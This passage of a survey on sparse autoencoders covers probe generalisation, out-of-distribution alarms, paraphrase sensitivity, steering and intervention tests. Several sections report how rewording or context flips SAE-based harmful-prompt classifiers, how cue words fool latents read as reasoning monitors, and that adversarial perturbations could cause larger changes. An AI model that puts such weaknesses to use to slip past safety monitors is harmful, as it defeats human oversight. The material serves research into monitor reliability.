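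The type of classifier may also have contributed. Goodfire's best SAE probe was a random forest and its best dense probe used XGBoost. Both methods split on one number at a time, and a latent is a more natural number to split on than one entry of an activation. Goodfire also tried logistic regression, so this can't be the whole explanation.

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) report that SAEs improve out-of-distribution generalization in image classification (*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*). They trained linear classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using either an image network's output or all the latents of an SAE trained on that output. The test images showed ImageNet classes in new photographs, sketches, deliberately difficult photographs, and art. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first without the SAE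 and then with it.

| Network | New photos | Sketches | Difficult photos | Art | Mean of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 75.0 → 75.5 | 62.2 → 63.4 | 58.2 → 61.8 | 75.2 → 66.3 | 67.6 → 66.7 |
| CLIP | 70.2 → 72.5 | 53.5 → 53.8 | 42.1 → 39.6 | 57.5 → 55.8 | 55.8 → 55.4 |
| ResNet | 68.6 → 66.4 | 28.8 → 25.4 | 5.0 → 2.6 | 27.3 → 23.2 | 32.4 → 29.4 |

The SAE helped in five of the twelve comparisons, and the mean fell for all three networks. With DINOv2, the SAE gained 3.6 points on difficult photographs but lost 8.8 points on art. Olson and colleagues suggest that the SAE did worse on ResNet because that network was trained only on ImageNet. They also note that the classifiers without SAEs might have improved with more tuning, which they lacked the computing resources to try. On these figures, the SAE's effect depends on the kind of shift, and the claim of a general improvement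 doesn't hold.

### Why a chosen latent fails

There are at least three ways to explain a failed transfer:

- The SAE may have missed the concept.
- The network may have no single concept of that kind, only narrower ones that happen to occur together in the training examples.
- The dictionary may contain a good latent that the search did not choose.

A better SAE would help if the SAE missed the concept, and better selection would help if the latent was badly chosen, but neither would help if the network itself lacks the concept.

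For harmful intent, the dense probe's AUROC of 0.999 shows that the information was in the activations. It does not show that the network has a single concept of harmful intent, because a dense probe can combine traces of violence, fraud, drugs and many other things. The same kind of probe did worse on the reconstructions, and this drop is clearer evidence because it must come from something the SAE left out. The improvement after fine-tuning on conversations also suggests that the SAE had missed something, and it agrees with the previous section's finding that an SAE trained on chats captures the refusal direction better than one trained on web text.

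A probe on reconstructions can use every latent, so if it transfers well and a sparse probe on the same SAE doesn't, the SAE has kept the information but spread it over too many latents for the sparse probe to use. This would happen if the SAE had split a single direction for harmful intent into many small clusters. A sparse probe could then combine enough clusters to cover the training prompts but miss new jailbreaks, which might fall outside those clusters.

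One can test for a bad choice of latent by searching again with labels from the new domain, as Heindrich and colleagues did. But if the search finds a different latent for every dataset, the network may simply have no general concept of answerability. A more informative test would choose latents using four of the five datasets together and evaluate them on the fifth. If one latent worked on all five, the original search would have picked the wrong one. Refitting the threshold separately would also show whether a latent no longer separates answerable from unanswerable questions or only activates more weakly.

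These experiments can't fully distinguish a network that lacks a general concept from an SAE that has split the concept into several features. As with feature splitting in general, telling them apart requires interventions on the network, which a later section covers.

### What the negative results imply about SAEs

The interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that tests of sparse probes are weak evidence about the quality of SAEs. He thinks a sparse probe might not transfer much better than a dense one even if the SAE perfectly divided activations into understandable concepts. In his view, these studies test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on few concepts, and the reasons to expect this were never strong. He would accept a test in which people rely on their understanding of the latents to choose which ones the probe may use.

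The pruning experiment in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* came close to this, but it used a language model instead of a person, and the gains were small. The paper nevertheless reflects some of Marks's doubt, since it allows that even a network's true features might give probes only a mild advantage.

A member of the DeepMind team replied to Marks that people need to detect harmful intent, so a large gap counts against SAEs whatever the cause. This seems right for anyone choosing a detector today. Marks's point matters more for someone asking whether the latents describe the network correctly, because a latent could describe the network well and still poorly match the concept in a human's dataset.

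Smith and colleagues wrote that their probing results alone would not have changed their plans. But other groups had found that SAEs also did worse than simpler methods at steering models and at removing knowledge from them, and problems such as absorption and low sensitivity were accumulating. The team therefore gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority and favoured topics such as comparing models with each other and studying models trained to deceive. They still expect SAEs to be useful for exploring unexplained behaviour, and they suggest that further work focus on the known flaws instead of on better reconstruction.

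### Using the SAE as an alarm

Even where its labels fail, an SAE might be able to warn that an input is unfamiliar. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, reasoned that an unusual input should need more latents, leave a larger reconstruction error, or both. They combine these in an "energy score":

F(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ)

Here s is the median reconstruction error on the training set, zᵢ is the strength of latent i, and pᵢ is the fraction of training examples on which that latent fires. With natural logarithms, a latent of strength 1 adds 2.2 to the score if it fires on 10% of training examples and 6.9 if it fires on 0.1%. The method needs an SAE whose number of active latents can vary, so the team used SAEs with an L1 penalty rather than TopK SAEs.

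They first trained a small version of GPT-2 on simple children's stories that contained no typos. The network read one character at a time, so a typo could not change how a word was split into tokens. When every word had a typo, the SAE at layer 6 used nearly 30% more distinct latents per story than on clean text. This number rose almost linearly with the share of words that had typos. Further training on the stories with the highest energy scores improved the network's performance on text with typos more than further training on those with the lowest scores, which suggests that the score measures something relevant to the network.

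Typos also increased the number of active latents in Llama 3.1 8B, and the SAE flagged successful jailbreak prompts as OOD. With typos in 5% of the words of multiple-choice questions, Llama's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. The latent count is harder to interpret in Llama than in the small network because a typo can also split a word into more tokens, so more latents may fire. The count may also be a poor guide to how much performance has dropped. GPT-4o mini, for which the team had no activations, lost 7 points at the same typo rate and only 13 with typos in 75% of words.

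Suresh and colleagues interpret the extra latents as spurious concepts that the network infers from unfamiliar text. The dictionary could also be responsible. If the activations move to directions it covers poorly (the faithfulness gap), it may need more latents to approximate them. The cause matters little if the extra latents serve only as an alarm for unfamiliar text, but it would be a mistake to assume that their labels describe what the model represents when it processes a typo.

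Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use the pattern of latents instead of their number. They trained TopK SAEs on several layers of an ImageNet classifier and stored the average latent activations for each class. For a new image, they compute the cosine similarity between its latents and the stored average for the predicted class, then average the similarities across layers. A low average marks the image as OOD.

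On eight datasets of images from outside ImageNet's classes, the method had a mean AUROC of 92.4% on a vision transformer, compared with 89.4% for the best of seven other methods. On ResNet-50 the improvement was only 0.3 points. Most of the improvement on the transformer came from textures, handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and medical scans, which are very different from ImageNet. On the two datasets most similar to ImageNet, the method was almost equal to the best alternative (72.6% for both on one, 87.3% and 87.2% on the other). Using several layers also explains some of the improvement, since a method that compares raw activations with their nearest neighbours improved even more when it used the same layers.

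The team also had a vision-language model label each latent from the ImageNet images that activated it most, then judge whether the labels of the most active latents fitted a new image. The labels fitted less often on OOD images, especially in later layers. This is unsurprising for objects outside ImageNet's classes, because the dictionary may have no suitable latent for them. The labels also fitted less often when only the style or quality of the image had changed, which is more worrying. So far the team has tried the method only on images.

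Both kinds of alarm check whether individual inputs are unusual, so they can miss failures in which none are. In the earlier dosage example, the parent latent missed every shorthand note, and the only change was that such notes became more common. Each note looked just like the shorthand in the training data, so neither score would be likely to flag it.

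## Controlled rewording: what changes when only the form of a text changes

When a latent fails in a new domain or language, the topic, vocabulary and style have usually changed together, so it is hard to tell which change caused the failure. Researchers narrow down the cause with rewording experiments. Some vary the form of a text but keep its meaning, and a latent that tracks the meaning should keep firing. Others insert a surface cue, such as the word "wait", into a text that lacks the concept, and the latent should stay inactive.

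If a latent stops firing when a text is reworded, whether that counts as a failure depends on what the latent is supposed to detect. A latent for the exact phrase "take two tablets daily" should stop firing when someone rewrites the phrase, but the same behavior is a failure if the latent was labeled "dosage instructions".

### Feature sensitivity

Feature sensitivity is how reliably a latent fires on new texts similar to its known examples. Tian and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini write the new texts from 15 snippets that activate the latent, including the ten they had found that activated it most strongly. They left the latent's label out of the prompt because, in early trials, including automatic labels, which were sometimes too general, made the new texts less likely to activate the latent. Someone who relies on a label will therefore probably see more misses than these scores suggest.

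Average sensitivity in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B was 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. Sensitivity also fell as width increased in all seven SAE designs the team tested with smaller dictionaries, including Matryoshka SAEs. Absorption is one reason latents fail to activate, but it is probably not the only one, because Matryoshka SAEs have much less absorption and still lost sensitivity as they got wider.

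### Paraphrases and the TopK cutoff

Another cause is competition between latents. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured the sensitivity of latents in TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2 by paraphrasing texts and checking which latents stayed active. Among rare latents, which fire on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, sensitivity fell from 0.650 in a dictionary of 3,072 latents with k = 32 to 0.585 in one of 12,288 latents with k = 128. Among latents that fire on at least half of inputs, it fell only from 0.998 to 0.956.

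Width and k both increased in that comparison, so the team also trained SAEs with every combination of three widths and three values of k. The sensitivity of rare latents averaged 0.645 at k = 32, 0.591 at k = 64 and 0.497 at k = 128, but differed by less than 0.02 between widths. Reconstruction improved as k grew, so choosing k by reconstruction alone would have led to the lowest sensitivity for rare latents.

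A latent can switch off completely when a modest change in the input puts its score just below a competitor's, as in the first section's worked example. Huang and colleagues found that in GPT-2, paraphrasing switched off 94% of the active latents closest to the cutoff and 0.6% of those furthest above it. One latent ranked 128th on the original text, the lowest rank that stays active when k = 128, and switched off when it ranked 155th on a paraphrase.

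These results seem to conflict with those of Tian and colleagues, who found that sensitivity fell with SAE width and rose with the number of active latents per token. The results probably differ because the two teams started from different examples. Tian and colleagues worked mostly from a latent's strongest examples, and a text that closely resembles those can more easily activate the latent when more latents can be active at once. Huang and colleagues counted every latent active on a text, however weakly, and a larger k admits more weak latents that a paraphrase can displace. They also averaged each text's token activations before applying the SAE, although they had trained it on single tokens, so their figures may not describe what happens at individual tokens.

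To remedy this, the team added a term to the training objective that penalises the SAE when, on the paraphrase, a latent that was active on the original text doesn't score clearly above the latents just below the cutoff. On texts not used to develop the method, the sensitivity of rare latents rose from 0.467 to 0.555, with almost no loss in reconstruction. The gain was small on Qwen2.5-1.5B (0.929 to 0.946), and there was no gain on Gemma 2 9B (0.647 to 0.639).

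Huang and colleagues do not determine whether the dropped latents represent lost concepts. Some rare latents may activate on the wording that a paraphrase removes, and training those to stay active would make them less accurate.

### Added context and wrappers

Text placed around a sentence can affect its latents more than edits to the sentence itself. Mei and Ma (2026) tested this in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* with 1,000 short prompts and 27 public SAEs for eight language models. They altered each prompt in six ways and compared the latents at the same phrase in every version. They used five templates for each kind of change, with three variants of each template.

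Their redistribution sensitivity score (RSS) selects latents that change a lot and keep changing in the same direction. A latent qualifies if it meets three conditions:

- Its average change is among the 400 largest.
- It responds to at least four of the five templates.
- At least 80% of those responses go the same way.

Up to 20 qualifying latents with the largest changes form a set S. The average size of their changes is

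MeanRSS = (1/|S|) Σ_{f∈S} (1/|V|) Σ_{v∈V} |a_f(x_v) − a_f(x₀)|

where a_f is the activation of latent f, x₀ is the original prompt and V is the set of variants. For instance, a latent whose activation changes by −4, −3, −5, −4 and 0 across the five templates has an average change of 3.2 and can qualify. One that changes by +5, −4, +5, −3 and +4 has a larger average, 4.2, but doesn't qualify because only three of its five responses agree.

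The examples below alter a sentence about Maya buying concert tickets. The sizes are relative to the average of the six kinds of change.

| Change | Example | Size of recurring changes | Active latents that switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant context | A sentence about an office window comes first | 1.47 | 47% |
| Distracting context | A note about ignoring bicycles comes first | 1.34 | 49% |
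| Instruction wrapper | A request to restate and answer comes first | 1.20 | 45% |
| Format wrapper | The label "Prompt:" comes first | 1.16 | 48% |
| Punctuation | A comma follows "tickets" | 0.53 | 19% |
| Word substitution | "Olivia" replaces "Maya" | 0.31 | 13% |

In all 27 SAEs, context and wrappers produced larger recurring changes on average than the two local edits. The changes were also predictable. On variants that Mei and Ma had not used for selection, the chosen latents moved in the expected direction 95% of the time, versus 76% for latents drawn at random from the same 400 candidates. When they left a whole template out of the selection and tested on it, the figure was still 89%.

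Adding a sentence changed half the latents mostly because it changed the network's activations, not because the dictionary failed. A language model uses attention to carry information forward from earlier text, so the activation at a given word partly depends on what came before. In the Pythia SAEs, blocking attention to the inserted context removed more than 90% of the latents' response to it. The six changes also do not all preserve meaning. Replacing Maya with Olivia changes who bought the tickets, yet it had the smallest effect.

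The results would be more worrying if the latents that switched off represented the sentence's content. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, come closer to testing this by adding adjectives to a noun. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the latents that fire on "shovel" should keep firing when "yellow" comes before it, perhaps joined by a few new ones. The team built 200 such sequences, with up to five adjectives each, and measured the fraction of the noun's original latents that were no longer active on it.

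In synthetic data with known features, sufficiently wide SAEs came close to this ideal, adding latents for a new feature while keeping the old ones. In real language models, changes in the active latents did not match how much a person would say the concept had changed. A TopK SAE that already has k active latents can't meet the ideal, because each latent that becomes active replaces another. But some of the latents active on the bare noun may not represent shovels. They might mark a noun that directly follows "a", for example, and should then switch off when another word comes between them.

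### When rewording changes a classifier's decision

To see whether these changes matter for monitoring, Mei and Ma trained linear classifiers to separate harmful from benign prompts using SAE latents from Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. They then kept the classifiers fixed and reworded the test prompts. AUROC stayed above 0.90 for every kind of change, but 4% to 10% of decisions flipped.

The size of the recurring changes hardly helped predict the errors. Reviewing the 20% of Gemma cases with the highest MeanRSS would have caught 19% of the errors, about as many as reviewing a random 20%. A large change is unlikely to cause an error if the classifier gives the changed latents no weight, if the changes cancel, or if they push the score further onto the correct side of the threshold.

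For prompts the classifier originally got right, Mei and Ma therefore combined two quantities to predict which ones it would get wrong on at least two of ten new variants. The first is the margin, or how far the original prompt's score lies on the correct side of the threshold. The second is how much the selected latents, usually about 20, reduce that margin on the variants used for selection. The table gives the AUROC of these predictions.

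| | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original margin alone | 0.863 | 0.901 |
| Margin adjusted for the selected latents | 0.935 | 0.958 |
| Margin adjusted for all latents | 0.965 | 0.964 |

A small set of latents accounts for most of the predictable errors. Resetting those latents to their original values in the classifier's input reversed about 72% of the errors on reworded prompts. An operator couldn't use this prediction on live traffic, though, because computing the margin requires knowing whether the prompt is harmful.

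The experiment also tested only the classifier's decision. Mei and Ma did not test whether the language model answered a reworded request differently, and resetting latents in the classifier's input does not change the model. A classifier could miss a reworded request that the model still refuses, or flag one that the model answers harmlessly.

These are ordinary variations in wording. Other researchers have studied perturbations optimised to change which latents fire, and an adversary could use these to cause larger changes.

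### Cues without the concept

Inserting a cue tests for the opposite error, in which a latent fires although its concept is absent. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to latents that seem to represent reasoning. Researchers often find such latents by comparing activations on step-by-step solutions and ordinary text. But step-by-step solutions also contain more phrases like "wait" and "let's break this down", so the comparison would also select a latent that responds only to those phrases.

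Ma and colleagues tested 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. In each, they took the 100 latents that best distinguished reasoning text from web text and found the tokens on which each latent fired most strongly. They then inserted a few of these tokens into web text, for example adding three at the start or scattering them through the passage. Between 45% and 90% of the latents fired more strongly as a result.

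That range includes small effects. In the 14 combinations with the models the team studied most closely, 44% of the latents showed a large effect, meaning their average activation rose by at least 0.8 standard deviations. Another 30% showed a medium or small effect, and 26% showed no meaningful one. The team tried several ways of inserting tokens and classified each latent by its strongest response, which makes finding an effect more likely. Even so, for a large share of these latents, inserting a few words raised the activation substantially even though the text contained no reasoning.

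The team then examined 248 of the latents that had not responded. They had Gemini 3 Pro guess what each latent detected, write texts that fitted the guess but contained no reasoning, and paraphrase the reasoning texts that activated the latent while keeping their logic. A text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it produced more than half of the latent's highest activation on the original reasoning texts, and a paraphrase counted if it produced less than 5% of that maximum. After up to ten rounds for each latent, Gemini judged none of the 248 to be a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to the way people introduce a plan or restate a problem.

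This is good evidence that the usual comparison doesn't show that a latent represents reasoning. It is weaker evidence that reasoning latents are unusually bad, because a model with ten rounds to find counterexamples could probably also find some for latents that represent concrete objects. Running the same procedure on latents with well-established labels would show how much of the failure is specific to reasoning.

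Ma and colleagues also offer a simplified model of why an SAE might learn the cue and lose the reasoning. An activation on reasoning text has one part that always lies along the same direction (the cue) and another that spreads over many directions and varies with how the text phrases the reasoning and divides it into steps, even when the meaning is the same. In this model, an L1 penalty of weight λ shrinks the strength along each direction by λ/2 and sets anything weaker than that to zero. As an invented example, suppose the cue has strength 1, the varying part has the same average energy spread at random over 100 directions, and λ is 0.4. The reconstruction then keeps 64% of the cue's energy and only about 1% of the varying part's. TopK has a similar effect because a few active latents can't cover 100 directions.

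However, the model assumes that the cue is the only thing reasoning texts have in common. If the network also had a single direction for, say, checking an earlier step, the penalty would affect that direction just as it affects the cue, and the SAE could keep it.

Ma and colleagues do not claim that SAEs contain no information about reasoning. Their tests don't rule out latents that respond to both a cue and some aspect of reasoning, or reasoning that the network represents across many latents or nonlinearly. In either case, a monitor that tracked one of these latents could still flag text that only sounds like reasoning and miss reasoning expressed in unfamiliar words.

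## Interventions: whether a feature does what its label says

A latent can fire on the right texts, however they are worded, without having the effect its label suggests, because its effect also depends on how later layers use its decoder direction. Someone who labels a latent "refusal" claims both that it fires when the model is about to refuse and that it helps cause the refusal. Testing the second claim requires an intervention.

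An intervention is itself a distribution shift, because later layers receive activations that the model may never produce unaided. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that observing natural activations generally isn't enough to determine an intervention's effect. Suppose every natural activation lies on the horizontal axis of a plane, where x₂ = 0. Two networks with outputs x₁ and x₁ − 20x₂ then behave identically on all natural inputs, but adding (1, 0.1) to the activation raises the first network's output by 1 and lowers the second's by 1. Any statistic computed from natural activations and outputs is the same for both networks, so it can't reveal even the sign of the effect.

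It is unclear how far real interventions go beyond natural activations. Guo and colleagues found that almost all of a typical steering change lay outside the space spanned by the activations they observed. But each group had at most eleven prompts, whose activations can differ along at most ten dimensions, so nearly any change would have fallen mostly outside that space.

### Discovery scores and causal effects

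Researchers usually pick latents with a discovery score, which measures how closely a latent's activation follows some behaviour on natural prompts. They then steer with the latents they picked or ablate them. To see whether the scores predict the effects, Guo and colleagues compared them with a quantity they call attribution:

α = E[Δ(H)ᵀ∇F(H)]

Here H is the activations, Δ(H) is the change the intervention makes to them, and F is the model's output, in this case the log-probability of the answer. The gradient ∇F measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in each entry of H. Anyone who can run the network can compute it with one backward pass per prompt.

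The team tested GPT-2, two sizes of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B on tasks such as naming capitals and simple arithmetic. They selected latents on 7,063 prompts and measured effects on 1,755 others. In one example, Gemma 2 9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" with probability 0.349. Ablating the latent with the highest discovery score hardly changed this probability. Ablating the 23rd-ranked latent raised it to 0.403, although this ablation changed the activations only a quarter as much. The team chose the example by a rule they wrote after seeing their overall results, so it only illustrates the problem.

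Fitting a linear probe to a latent's activation turns its discovery score into a prediction of how much the output should change. In the median case, the attribution estimate of steering's effect was only 2.8% to 4.6% of that prediction, depending on the model. For small steering steps, the estimate matched the real effect almost exactly.

For ablations that had any effect, the gradient gave the right sign 91% to 97% of the time and the probe 17% to 35%. The probe scored below the 50% expected from guessing because it read only the last token of the prompt. It therefore predicted no change for latents that fired only on earlier tokens, and the team counted those predictions as wrong. Probes that averaged over tokens avoided most of this problem but still overestimated the effects overall.

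Attribution was also better for choosing latents. Among the candidates selected by the main discovery method, it ranked the latent with the largest steering effect first in 16 of 28 comparisons, compared with 3 for the discovery score. But attribution estimates only the effects of small changes. When the team steered at five times a latent's highest natural activation, the real effect differed from the estimate by more than half for most latents. Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its maximum, so gradients may be of little use for predicting the effects in demonstrations like that. A large attribution doesn't confirm a label either, because a latent may affect an answer for reasons its label doesn't cover.

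### Whether a latent has one effect

A latent that affects the model's output may affect it differently on each prompt. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues measured this in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), using three 65,000-latent SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. They removed each latent from the SAE's reconstruction on up to 64 prompts where it fired, and recorded the change in the model's logits (its scores for every possible next token).

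If a latent works as a fixed direction, these changes should all point the same way. The team measured this by averaging the cosine similarity over all pairs of prompts. The average is 1 if the changes agree perfectly, and −0.33 if two of four prompts give one change and the other two give its exact opposite. The team also tested for weaker patterns, such as changes that lie along one axis or within a space of a few dimensions.

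The first group of latents came from a task of identifying which country a city is in. The table covers the latents with enough prompts to analyse.

| SAE | Latents | One consistent direction | Other low-dimensional pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 14.0% |
| TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 36.3% |
| Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 | 30.3% |

The second group came from tasks that depend on the prompt, such as finding an earlier use of a phrase and copying the word that followed it. Of 239 selected latents, counted once per task, 159 fit none of the categories and 74 had diffuse effects. Only three had one consistent direction.

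The effect of a copying latent that works well should change with the prompt, because copying "apple" and copying "car" require raising different logits. The result for countries is more surprising. Hoang and colleagues suggest that removing "France" might favour other countries in one sentence and other languages in another.

The low counts are better evidence against using a latent as a fixed steering direction than against its label. The ReLU selection originally contained 12,900 latents, a fifth of the dictionary, and it is unlikely that so many represent a city's country. The test also covers the whole vocabulary, so a latent that always promoted "France" could fail if the rest of its effect varied. The nationality latents that Lim and colleagues studied might fail too, even though they mostly kept the sign of their contribution to nationality words on new prompts.

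### Predicting side effects before steering

Testing every latent this way takes a lot of compute. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to use statistics available beforehand to predict which latents would steer cleanly. For 300 latents in each of four models, Duan added the latent's decoder direction at the last token of various Wikipedia passages and measured stability and side effects. Stability is how closely the change in logits on each passage aligns with the average change, ignoring sign. Side effects are the number of latents in a later layer that move noticeably, divided by the size of the change in logits.

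The best single predictor differed between models. In GPT-2 small, it was the crowding of a latent's decoder direction, which correlated at 0.47 with the number of later latents that moved. In Pythia-70M and Llama 3.1 8B, the best predictor of that number was how strongly the decoder direction directly affects the logits (0.39 and 0.46). In Gemma 2 2B, the length of the encoder direction predicted stability (0.35). Some of these correlations may simply reflect the size of the intervention, since a stronger intervention moves more latents.

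A better test is whether a model that combines several predictors can identify clean latents outside its training data. Duan ranked held-out latents, took 25 to 32 from each end of the ranking, and steered with them on new passages. An asterisk marks differences that were not statistically significant.

| Model | Stability: predicted clean / messy | Side effects: predicted clean / messy |
|---|---|---|
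| GPT-2 small | 0.610 / 0.538 | 3.49 / 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 / 0.803 | 0.68 / 0.71* |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 / 0.214* | 0.433 / 0.450 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 / 0.212* | 0.209 / 0.281 |

Screening helped on both measures only in GPT-2, and there the difference in side effects is not significant after the strictest correction for multiple tests. In Gemma and Llama, even the latents predicted to be clean had effects that barely shared a direction. The Gemma result agrees with what Hoang and colleagues found.

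It is unknown whether the predictions hold at strengths people would use in practice. Duan's main tests multiplied the decoder direction by 1. In GPT-2, the advantage in side effects had already weakened at a strength of 2. Steering Gemma 2 9B towards a topic can take strengths in the hundreds.

### A latent that predicts a response but hardly controls it

*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026), a study of cultural reasoning, shows the gap between reading and controlling especially clearly. Each prompt gave a model a situation, a country and a false statement about the country's customs. For example, a prompt might say that people in Indonesia open gifts immediately, when the documented custom is to wait. A model resists the false statement if its advice still follows the documented custom.

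In Qwen-3.5-27B, a single latent predicted resistance before the model began its answer. Its AUROC was 0.83 to 0.87 from layer 34 on, compared with 0.91 to 0.92 for a probe on the full activation. The latent was active in 89% of cases where the model resisted and 37% where it didn't. When the stated custom was true, it was active in 65% of cases where the model's advice departed from the custom and 17% where the advice followed it. So the latent seems to track whether the model is about to go against what it was told, whether what it was told is true or false.

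The team then set the latent's value while the model wrote 200 answers. Without an intervention, the model resisted in 46.2% of them. Switching the latent off did not change this rate. Switching it on raised the rate to 49.5%, and tripling the value did not raise it further. The rate was 3.5 points higher than when a random latent was switched on, with a 95% interval from 0 to 7.

The intervention did affect the output, changing the wording of at least 83% of the answers. Erasing the false statement from the activations before layer 24 raised resistance from 47.0% to 76.5%, so the model's response was not fixed. Erasing it after layer 36 raised resistance by only 7.5 points, because by then the model had mostly taken in the statement. The latent becomes predictive at around that depth, and may reflect a response that is already largely determined. A monitor could still use the latent, but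 someone who wanted the model to resist false claims would have to intervene elsewhere.

### The dispute over steering

Early results with steering were mixed. In 2024, O'Brien and colleagues amplified refusal features. According to Duan, this kind of steering improved the intended safety behaviour but made the model worse at unrelated tasks. Hoang and colleagues cite work from the same year by Durmus and colleagues, in which steering a latent had effects that one would not expect from the texts that activate it. But SAEs did well in a 2024 study by Karvonen and colleagues, where they gave the best available trade-off for stopping a model from writing regular expressions (text-search patterns) in its code.

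In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering methods on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each of four layers, they took 500 concepts from the labels of Gemma Scope SAEs and steered the model towards each concept as it responded to ordinary instructions. A language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so 1, 2 and 2 give 1.5, and a single 0 gives 0.

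Prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs did worse than even difference-in-means, a simple baseline that takes the average activation on examples with the concept and subtracts the average on examples without it. The baselines learned from examples written for each concept, whereas the SAE relied on a label based on what activates the latent. A low score could therefore mean that the latent can't steer the model or that its label doesn't describe its effect.

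Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) replied that SAEs are good for steering if one selects the right features. They distinguish input features, which mainly capture patterns in the text, from output features, which affect the output in ways people can understand. A feature's "output score" estimates how well it will steer. They report that choosing features by this score recovers much of the performance that SAEs lost in *AxBench*.

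In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) also defend SAEs but attribute the problem mainly to the labels. They matched latents in Gemma 2 9B to the tags that Stack Exchange users give their posts, such as "baseball". A latent matched a tag if it fired on a large share of the words in posts with that tag but not in other posts. They kept the 50 best matches and tuned the steering strength for each latent separately, trying values from 100 to 575.

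On several forums, the results came close to *AxBench*'s score for LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small number of extra weights. They remained below prompting overall, but the gap had mostly closed on the rating for including the concept. Filtering by output score helped only modestly. Latents chosen purely by when they fire could therefore steer well, which seems to contradict Guo and colleagues. But the studies had different aims: Jørgensen and Hansen used very strong steering to force a topic into the text, while Guo and colleagues asked how a latent affects the probability of a particular answer.

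The comparison with LoRA also favors SAEs, because the LoRA score comes from *AxBench*'s concepts and the new SAE scores come from 50 well-matched tags. Prompting also scored higher on these tags than on *AxBench*'s concepts, so the tags may be easier. When Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random latents with their original labels, the results were about as poor as in *AxBench*. The two sides can both be right, because some latents steer well, but a latent picked from a dictionary by its automatic label probably won't. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage to the model and recommend it more for research than for production.

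### Splitting or entanglement

Splitting and entanglement should produce different results in these tests. If an SAE has split a concept among several latents, ablating one should do little, because the others still supply the concept, but ablating them all should have a large effect. If a latent's direction entangles several concepts, ablating or amplifying it should have a clear effect, partly on things the label doesn't mention.

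Guo and colleagues give a simple example of how a concept shared between latents can mislead. Suppose two latents always have the same strength, but the network uses only the second. A probe on the first predicts that raising it by 1 will raise the output by 1, but the real effect is 0. They point out that splitting and absorption can make latents depend on each other in this way.

Some of the results above fit this pattern. In *AxBench*, difference-in-means steered better than the SAE latents, which suggests that the network often had a usable direction that the chosen latent missed. In a task where the model learned labels for groups of words, Hoang and colleagues ablated nine TopK latents together, and accuracy fell from 100% to 18.4%. Ablating nine others that fired about as often and as strongly left accuracy at 93.6% on average. The function may be divided among the first nine, although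 this doesn't show that all of them matter. The resistance latent in Qwen could also be one of many that carry the response. But a latent that merely reflects an earlier decision would also have little effect by itself, so distinguishing these explanations would require intervening on the whole group.

The side effects that Duan found for crowded latents fit either explanation. Their neighbours may represent separate concepts with overlapping directions (entanglement), or fragments of one split concept, in which case a broad effect is hardly a side effect. Lim, Dasari and colleagues found that crowded latents were the most likely to reappear after retraining, so the most reproducible latents may be among the harder ones to steer cleanly. The two studies used different dictionaries, so this needs a direct test.

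When researchers amplified refusal features, the model lost general ability. This looks most like entanglement, which could be in the dictionary or in the network. A latent trained on too few harmful requests might blend refusal with something else, such as hedging, or the network itself might use the same direction for refusing and for other tasks. Steering with a refusal direction found without an SAE would help to distinguish these explanations, because a similar loss would point to the network. The experiment would also need a control that adds a random direction of the same length, since any strong enough push can damage a model. Testing whether chat training linked refusal to other tasks would require the same interventions on the base model.

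## Before-and-after studies of fine-tuned models

Researchers can study how fine-tuning changed a model's features by comparing the model with the version it started from. They usually freeze an SAE trained on the original model, run both versions on the same text, and pass both sets of activations through that SAE. Because each latent keeps its decoder direction, they don't need to match latents between separately trained dictionaries.

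If different latents fire after fine-tuning, the model may now represent the text differently. It is also possible that the dictionary no longer fits the model's activations, in which case the latents that fire may mean very little, or that the activations moved only slightly and the SAE amplified the change.

Split latents can easily magnify a change in this way. In the earlier time-of-day example, 24 latents are spaced 15° apart. If only one may fire, an activation that lies 7° from one latent and 8° from the next will fire the first. If fine-tuning then rotates the activation by 2° toward the second latent, it lies 9° from the first and 6° from the second. The cosine similarity between the old and new activations is 0.999, and the reconstruction error falls from 1.5% to 1.1% of the activation's squared length. But the second latent now fires instead of the first, so the two versions have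 no active latents in common.

### Chat models in a base model's dictionary

In 2024, Kissane and colleagues found that SAEs trained on base models usually work on the chat versions too, and attributed this to the similarity of the two models' activations. In *Feature Drift* (2026), Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues tested that explanation on six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They trained TopK SAEs with 65,536 latents and k = 100 on each base model at three depths, using general pre-training text.

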